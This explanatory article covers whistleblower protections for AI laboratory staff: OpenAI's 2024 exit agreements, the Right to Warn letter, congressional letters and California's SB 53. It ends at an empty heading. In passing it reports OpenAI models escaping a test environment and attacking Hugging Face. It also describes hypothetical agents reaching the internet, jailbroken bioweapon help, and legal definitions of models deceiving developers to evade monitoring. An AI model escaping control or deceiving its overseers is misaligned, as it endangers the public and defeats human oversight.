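# Whistleblower protections for AI laboratory employees and the pace of AI development

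## How an insider's report could slow an AI laboratory

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who could act on it, such as a manager, a government agency, a journalist or the public. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for certain reports, and many were written in response to fraud, unsafe workplaces and wasted public money. Since 2024, some AI employees and sympathetic legislators have sought similar protection for staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have had some success. OpenAI dropped exit terms that had threatened the equity of departing staff who criticised it, and California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, with whistleblower protections that took effect in January 2026.

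Supporters mostly defend these protections as a way to get information to people who need it. The protections may or may not also slow AI development. If an employee reports a dangerous test result, the company might shelve the model, or the only effect might be a week of headlines.

### What counts as a protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate against the employee, whether by dismissal, demotion or some other penalty. Many honest reports are not protected. For US federal employees, a retaliation claim requires that the worker hold a covered position and make a protected disclosure, and that the employer act against the worker because of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). Other laws define each of these elements differently. Some protect only reports to Congress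 or an inspector general, while others protect public statements, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. The time allowed for filing a complaint ranges from 30 days under one federal law to three years under another.

According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, a wronged employee typically sues or complains to an agency, asking for money or their old job back. Neither remedy obliges the company to fix the model the employee complained about, so any slowdown would have to come from what the report's recipients do with the information.

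### Why outsiders depend on employees

Anyone can test a released model, but an unreleased model runs only inside the company, and outsiders know only what the company publishes about it, by choice or because a law requires it. In 2024, companies published little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 large developers on openness. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. These figures predate SB 53, which requires developers to publish more.

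Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model know enough to recognise its risks. Governments could also learn of dangers through testing before release, outside audits or incident reports, but the United States had made almost none of these mandatory when Bullock and Arnold wrote. In its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, likewise judges that employees can detect risks much better than any hypothetical regulator.

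Financial enforcement agencies can rely heavily on insiders even when they have strong powers of their own. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, came from whistleblower tips. These cases are good evidence that insiders have useful information, but they are weaker evidence that reports would help with dangers that no law prohibits, because they involved broken laws and money the government could collect.

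A recent episode shows the same dependence in AI. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between the power of AI and human control over it widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought that they could still fix the problems. Readers cannot check any of this from outside, which makes such reports valuable but also calls for care, since people who are alarmed are more likely to call a reporter than people who are not.

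### The gap in ordinary law

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, ordinarily covers their staff. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who takes information to a public authority, a superior at work, or a colleague whose job allows them to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and it carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

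Section 1102.5 covers reports of a "violation", so it may not protect an employee who reports dangerous but legal conduct. LawAI gave an example before SB 53 passed. Safety testing shows that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its refusals), gives extremely effective help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests takes the results to the government. Unless the company broke some law or regulation, firing the employee would not breach section 1102.5.

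Bullock and Arnold describe a harder hypothetical case. Evaluators find that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a charge that fits, but the employee has to decide whether to report beforehand, when the illegality is at best highly uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a company releases a model in breach of its own safety policy and may break no law. SB 53 has since narrowed the gap for some employees and some dangers, and has made it illegal for the largest developers to breach their own safety policies.

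In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

California law recognises danger without illegality when the danger is to staff. CSU Dominguez Hills' notice to employees, *whistleblower protection act*, lists unsafe working conditions beside violations of law as a subject of protected reports. An engineer who reports a hazard in the machine room is therefore better protected than one whose report concerns a danger to the public. Laws elsewhere also cover public dangers. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and LawAI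 cites comparable wording for railroad workers and for employees in Illinois. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes that New York also protects reports of serious public risks.

The common law (law that courts make case by case) typically forbids firings that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI objects that even lawyers find it hard to predict whether a court will apply this rule. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gives an agency the test results of a dangerous but lawful model may therefore lack both protection against dismissal and immunity from a lawsuit.

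### From a report to a delay

For a report to slow a laboratory directly, five things have to happen in order.

1. An employee sees a danger. This depends on which tests the company runs and whom it allows to see the results.
2. The employee is free to speak. Contracts, unpaid equity and the law on retaliation all bear on this.
3. The report reaches a recipient, who must read it and understand it.
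4. The recipient has power to act. A chief executive can halt a training run with an email. An agency needs stop power, meaning legal authority to halt a company's training, testing or release of a model. A journalist has only publicity.
5. The company holds work back, because it chooses to or because somebody compels it.

Whistleblower protection mainly makes employees freer to speak. It can also help them deliver a report, where a law sets up a hotline or an internal channel, but it does little to give the recipient power to act. If no statute forbids what the company is doing, the employee may lack protection, and the agency that receives the report may have nothing to enforce. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises this problem with the new law, under which California's Attorney General may receive reports of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene without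 a legal violation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that employees notice 80% of dangers, 80% of their reports reach a recipient, 10% of recipients have the power to act, and those who do hold work back 80% of the time. If half of employees feel free to speak, about 2.6% of dangers end in a delay. A perfect protection law that frees every employee to speak doubles the figure to about 5%, which is still low mainly because so few recipients have the power to act.

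The possibility of a report could also slow a laboratory, even if nobody makes one. A manager who knows that staff can go to an agency or the press may order another month of tests to avoid having to explain later why nobody ran them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a related fear. He thinks companies worry that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Such caution would be hard to detect, since a launch delayed by a nervous manager looks much like one delayed by a software bug. Fear of a report could also backfire, because a nervous manager can show the test results to fewer people or skip the test, and both take less time than fixing the model.

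### Three ways to be slower

"Slowing AI" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A release delay makes one product ship later. For example, Halden plans to launch a model in March, but a tester reports that it gives usable advice on nerve agents. Halden launches it in May with better filters, and work on the next model continues throughout the delay.

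In a training pause, one company stops some of its training for a time. For example, an engineer at Halden reports that AI agents in a training run have found a way onto the open internet. Halden stops all runs of that type for three weeks, repairs the barrier and restarts them.

The pace of AI development slows when the best available systems improve more slowly overall. For example, if reports at several companies led Halden and all its rivals to add a long safety review to every generation of models, abilities that users would have had in 2028 would arrive in 2029.

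How much a release delay sets back the best available systems depends on competitors. If Halden is two months ahead of its nearest rival and holds a model back for five months, users get an equally capable model from the rival after two. The loss is the shorter of the delay and the lead, so there is none if the company was not ahead. The developer's own staff can still use the model during a release delay, including for research on its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Axios, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A training pause has longer-lasting effects because later models build on the halted work, though the company can often use the idle computers for something else. Pace could also fall without any visible delay if researchers everywhere became more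 careful.

### Brake or information

On one view, insider reporting slows AI laboratories down. Wiblin argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak publicly, have achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing. He also thinks this pressure will matter more as events speed up, because governments often will not have time to legislate. The companies' replies to the Axios report give this view some support. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back at a commercial cost, and it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a recent model.

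The claim that an insider's report could slow a laboratory is a prediction, and Business Today gives stronger security as the reason for Anthropic's delay. The harder problem is that a danger that alarms an employee may also alarm managers, so a company that stops after a report might have stopped anyway because of its own test results.

The rival view is that reporting informs people without slowing development. Bullock and Arnold make the legal case for this view. The federal bill they examined, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would not keep a company from going to market or prescribe any safety practice; an employer would comply by not punishing people who report. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that such a rule could ever significantly hinder innovation. They favour the bill and so have reason to play down its burden, but they describe the duty correctly. Bommasani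 and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general adds little burden, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also record a complaint from critics that disclosure can become "transparency washing", a pursuit of openness that changes nothing of substance.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bullock and Arnold are writing about the cost of obeying a whistleblower law and Wiblin about what happens after someone speaks up. A law that costs a company nothing to obey could still protect an employee whose report ends a training run. In practice, the two views differ on whether anyone who receives a report can and will stop the work, and whether the company would have stopped without it. Older industries offer cases for comparison. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) collected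 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, though mainly to learn what makes people come forward.

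## The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI and the Right to Warn letter

Whistleblowing cannot slow AI development if employees are too afraid to report. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing much of what they had earned there unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first news story. The episode is a useful test because hundreds of well-informed people may have become freer to speak on a known date, so outsiders can examine what they said next and how OpenAI responded.

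### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described the papers in two reports in May 2024. The site North County Cruisers carries the full text of the second, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the central passage of the first on his blog.

OpenAI staff often received most of their pay as equity. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, and people in Silicon Valley tend to think of it as theirs. Employees of a listed company such as Google can sell it on the stock market. OpenAI was private, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale in which the company let current and former employees sell some of their holdings. OpenAI could therefore hurt former employees by cancelling their equity or excluding them from every tender offer.

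According to Piper, employees agreed in their onboarding papers to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims against the employer, so even a careful reader would have expected signing it to be a formality. The document OpenAI gave departing staff was much longer and contained several other promises.

The most important was a non-disparagement agreement, which barred signers for life from criticising the company, even with public facts or opinions. Signers also promised to keep the agreement itself secret, so admitting that it existed was a breach. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post about the affair, reproduces a clause that made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke these promises. The clause set no upper limit, so the damages for a critical blog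 post could in principle have exceeded everything its author owned.

The contract also forbade signers to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The forum post originally treated this as a ban on anything that might harm the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. The post now includes a note acknowledging that he may be right, though the non-disparagement term was severe either way.

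Companies that want departing employees to stay silent usually offer them extra severance pay. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity from those who would not agree. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

Short deadlines added to the pressure to sign. The governing documents allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week left little time to find a lawyer, understand a complicated contract and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, and most people signed.

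One departing employee refused to sign the first exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. Equity he could never sell would be worth very little, but the company could still truthfully say that it had not taken anything away. OpenAI's governing documents gave it absolute discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

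The secrecy clause made all this hard to see from outside. If a dozen researchers leave a company without complaining, a journalist or an official may reasonably conclude that they had few complaints. Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a silent former OpenAI employee had no complaints or was contractually barred from voicing them.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI asked him to choose between keeping his equity and being free to criticize the company.

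Kokotajlo valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. A profile in TIME put it at about $2 million. Both figures are estimates because equity in a private company has no market price. Kokotajlo guessed that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. If $1.7 million was 85%, the family had about $2 million in total, including $300,000 in other assets.

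If Daniel Kokotajlo signed OpenAI's exit agreement, he would keep his $1.7 million in vested equity but could never criticise the company, and could owe damages if he did. If he refused, he might lose all of the equity 60 days after leaving. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anybody's vested equity, but in April 2024 he had no way of knowing whether he would be the first. Even if he had thought there was only a one in five chance that the company would cancel his, his expected loss would have been $340,000, more than everything else his family owned. The threat could therefore silence people even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out, so it is a weak defence to say that nobody lost any equity.

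After refusing to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He could say that OpenAI spent too little on safety research, but he could not publish an internal test result. He was risking $1.7 million for the right to voice opinions and comment on public facts.

He and his wife decided that this was worth more than the money, and he refused to sign. OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity, including that of people who had not signed, so he did not have to give his up.

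Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, signed the exit agreement. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had sold her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest and that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not cover reasonable criticism, and lawyers later told her that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. She thought signing probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word and can be trusted with secrets. Her case suggests that removing the equity threat would not free everyone to speak, because it was not the only thing that kept people quiet.

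### Altman's apology and the signatures

Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

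On 22 May, Vox published documents that were hard to reconcile with these accounts. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly told employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. The incorporation papers of the company that managed the equity, dated 10 April 2023, allowed OpenAI to claw equity back, and all three signatures on them were Altman's.

Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman knew about the clauses. The signatures alone do not prove this, because executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Kwon's letter is harder to explain, because a single sentence made its meaning obvious. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Todor Markov, one of the former employees who filed a court brief in 2025, later accused Altman of lying about what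 he had known.

The contract also angered current employees, whose own equity would be subject to the same rules when they left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a company meeting on 22 May.

The dispute over what Altman knew matters because a promise not to retaliate reassures employees only to the extent that they trust the person making it. Those who believed he had misled them about the old threat had less reason to trust that he would not make a new one.

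### Whom OpenAI released

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce non-disparagement terms, according to a message seen by CNBC and reported on NBC Los Angeles. The company also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

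A mutual agreement also binds the company not to criticise the employee, and senior people are more likely to negotiate one. Piper said the exception for mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who left that month. The exception may therefore have covered some of the best-informed people.

OpenAI's descriptions of the release were inconsistent. In May it confirmed that it was freeing "a majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By August a spokesperson was saying that the company had voided the provisions in May for all current and former employees, the Press Herald (2024) reported. Either OpenAI had also ended the mutual agreements, or the spokesperson left out the exception for them.

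Few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. The forum post listed some of the former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed. It identified five who had publicly confirmed their release, about 1% of that estimate, and a handful of others, including Kokotajlo, who had never been bound. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone.

Most of the silence has a more innocent explanation. One former employee wrote under the post that his email freed him from the non-disparagement term but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He thought he could not announce his release, and he spoke only after asking human resources for permission. Others may have had nothing to say. Piper had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. OpenAI probably did release most people,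 and the number who said so publicly is a poor guide to how many.

Some of the emails said that OpenAI was "releasing" the person from the non-disparagement term, while others said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Barnes pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal status of an informal email was unclear.

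OpenAI was vaguer still about tender offers. When Vox asked whether it would exclude people who did not sign, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. CNBC later reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Under the lower cap, a former employee with $10 million in equity would have needed five sales instead of one, while someone with $1.7 million would have been unaffected. Control over sales continued to worry people long after the gag terms were gone. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would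 happen to it. He did not say that this kept him from criticising OpenAI, but someone in his position has an obvious reason to be careful about doing so.

The non-disparagement terms may also have affected the people who would receive reports. The forum post's list included senior staff at the US and UK government institutes for AI safety, though several people on the original list turned out never to have signed. The post expressed doubt that anyone could evaluate a laboratory properly while legally bound not to criticise it. A commenter replied that officials in such posts rarely criticise companies in public anyway, because they want to seem impartial. That is a fair point about public statements, but it is less reassuring about the rare case when an official needs to raise an alarm.

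### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It asked all advanced AI companies for commitments that went well beyond dropping OpenAI's exit terms. Eleven of the signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

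The signatories believed AI could bring great benefits but listed risks ranging from worse inequality and manipulation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they knew with governments. They therefore saw current and former employees as among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem.

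The Right to Warn letter pointed to the gap in the law described earlier. It said ordinary whistleblower protections would do little to help its signatories because these protections "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
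2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

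The first principle would have prohibited both of OpenAI's threats, to cancel equity and to block its sale. The fourth was the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

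OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to TIME. It did not say in its response whether it would adopt any of the principles. Google DeepMind did not respond to the magazine.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the spirit of the letter was sensible and that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist. But he said that disclosing confidential information from a leading laboratory could be "outright dangerous", and that the fourth principle would let safety staff do it whenever they thought it justified. He added that laboratories had long tolerated public worrying about AI, provided nobody leaked secrets. He said that if safety researchers became known as people who might ruin a launch or attack it afterwards, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

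The danger he had in mind could arise when an employee has to support a claim with evidence. The employee may have to describe specific prompts and outputs to prove that a model helps with biological weapons, or reveal a weakness to prove that a laboratory has poor security. Rivals could also learn how to train better models from a leak about risks, which could speed up AI development.

Achiam's objection applies mostly to the fourth principle, since the third explicitly protects trade secrets. It also overstates what the signatories asked for, because they accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process. But it does point to a problem, which is who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the company and the employee disagreed about that, a promise not to punish leaks would be most valuable but also least believable.

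Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed his prediction about meetings. She said that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account is one person's experience at one company, but it is direct testimony that employees can delay a release by objecting internally, which the public disclosures of 2024 cannot show.

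### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

Other OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2024 and wrote to its chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post first reported the story on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage employees and investors from raising concerns with regulators. The whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce these rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Charles Grassley, whose office had obtained their letter, said that OpenAI's policies seemed to chill whistleblowers' right to speak up and to receive compensation for it. The SEC pays rewards for useful tips, and a contract that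 waived them would remove one of the main reasons to come forward.

OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

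Even if the SEC complaint about gag clauses had fully succeeded, it would have done little about dangerous models. The SEC could have fined OpenAI over its contracts or made it rewrite them, and employees would have been safer in approaching the agency. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and the complaint gave it no reason to examine a training run.

On 22 July five US senators sent Altman twelve questions in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other term that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. A question more relevant to the pace of AI development was whether OpenAI would give US agencies its next foundation model to test before release.

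Kwon replied on 31 July. OpenAI pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements and said it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. On tender offers, Kwon repeated only that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the senators' question about blocking sales.

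On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether the company had allowed it. He also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May. Later in August, other members of Congress set a deadline of 22 August for answers about the company's telephone line for staff concerns, its employee handbook and its safety processes, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

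The letters made OpenAI's promises somewhat firmer by getting the company to repeat them to people who could embarrass it for breaking them. But a letter from a senator is only a request, so none of these could compel OpenAI to delay a launch. Most of their questions were about contracts and procedures. The exception was about testing the next model, though testing a model does not give the tester the power to stop it.

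### Whether any release moved

Once they were free to speak, former employees mostly talked about OpenAI as an institution. Kokotajlo said publicly that the company had never made the shift towards safety research that he had hoped for. In August 2024 he told Goldman that nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025).

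These disclosures were important, and outsiders could hardly have worked out the departure figure on their own. But none identified a particular model as too dangerous to release. A manager reading them would have found reasons to worry about the company's reputation but nothing specific to fix before the next launch.

OpenAI's schedule shows no obvious effect either. GPT-4o had launched in mid-May, before the release emails. By the end of May, OpenAI had announced that it was training a new flagship model and forming a safety and security committee. The reports by Vox, CNBC and Bloomberg on the exit terms do not mention any product that the company held back as a result. This is weak evidence, since outsiders would not see any unannounced extra testing, and the new committee might have prompted some. But there is no good candidate for a delay that would support the claim that the disclosures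 slowed OpenAI down.

OpenAI pulled one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, that month after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled hers and that she had declined to let OpenAI use her voice. The company said it was working to pause Sky while it dealt with questions about how it had chosen the voices. A specific complaint from one outsider, who might have sued, got a feature withdrawn faster than a group of safety researchers got a launch delayed. Sky was also only one of several voices, so OpenAI lost little by removing it.

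What OpenAI stood to lose probably explains much of the pattern. The exit terms had existed for about five years, and the company abandoned them six days after the first Vox story. Rewriting a contract is almost free, and keeping the old terms would have angered the staff OpenAI most wanted to retain. A company that postpones a flagship model loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, so publicity strong enough to change a contract may be much too weak to delay a launch.

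Barnes thought confidentiality agreements restrained safety criticism more than non-disparagement terms did, because almost any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company would break them. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less willing to collaborate on research. OpenAI no longer punished former employees for their opinions, but one who wanted to publish a worrying test result was in nearly the same position as before. Former employees also know less over time about what the company is building.

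The change could plausibly still affect the pace of AI development in the longer run. The old terms could also deter current employees, because someone who spoke out and lost their job could lose their vested equity too. Removing that threat made it less risky for employees to speak out while they still had inside knowledge, and some of those who signed public letters in 2026 might not have done so under the old rules. California has since made part of OpenAI's voluntary change a legal requirement through SB 53, which bans certain gag contracts. These effects would be spread over years and mixed with many other causes, so they would be hard to detect even if they were large.

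The change could also have had the opposite effect, by making resignation more attractive to the most worried employees, who could now leave and still criticise the company. Askell's colleagues listened to her because she worked with them. A researcher who leaves can tell newspapers what is wrong with the next launch but can no longer ask, as an employee, for a delay.

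## What California's SB 53 protects and what it leaves out

California's SB 53 mainly helps current employees, who can still argue about a launch or a training run before it happens, whereas OpenAI's concessions in 2024 mainly helped people who had already left the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025).

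Any employee may report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53, but only a smaller group, the covered employees, may report a danger when no law has been broken. Most of the argument over SB 53 concerns how small that group is and how large the danger has to be.

### Reports of broken laws

Section 1102.5, the general statute described earlier, already protected any employee who reported a violation. SB 53 left it in place and made more conduct illegal, which gave employees more to report. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the act's text, including the new duties.

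SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, and how they check their safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

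All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

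LawAI considers these additions the main success of the whistleblower provisions. A company's false published safety claim is now itself a violation, whereas before 2026 an employee who knew of one often had no violation to report.

### Reports of dangers that break no law

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Like everyone else, these employees may report violations of the law. They may also report company activities that create "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The definition of a critical safety incident therefore determines who may report a danger, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers they may report. Several commentators have confused the two definitions.

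In the Labor Code, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury or loss of or damage to property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
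4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Companies must report a slightly narrower set of incidents to the state. That set includes the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

It is unclear how many employees have responsibility for such risks. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only those on it who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. How the law is read could matter to people in the position of the three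 safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It is the risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a model, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. A single incident has to cause that harm, and in it the model must do one of three things:

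- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form outside AI models. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of equity does not count as a loss of property, so a predicted crash in the company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

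The definition sets a precise threshold for the size of the harm but gives almost no guidance on its probability. Suppose an employee thinks one model has a 60% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 5,000. The expected number of deaths is 24 for the first model and 50 for the second. The employee cannot report the first danger under this provision, however likely it is, because 40 deaths are too few. They can report the second only if a 1% chance is "material", which the act does not define.

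The single-incident requirement also excludes some large harms, such as LawAI's example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Misuse by people is another gap. An attack on hospitals would count if a model carried it out on its own, but if a criminal gang directs the model, the attack has a form of human oversight and falls outside the definition no matter how many patients die.

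The financial threshold may matter less than it seems to, because the employee must also believe that there is a danger to "public health or safety". A model that stole $2 billion from banks on its own would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but a purely financial theft may not be a danger of that kind.

The definition does, however, cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer works on, even one below the 10^26 threshold. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a small model as long as the company had also trained a large one.

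### Who may receive a report, and how sure an employee must be

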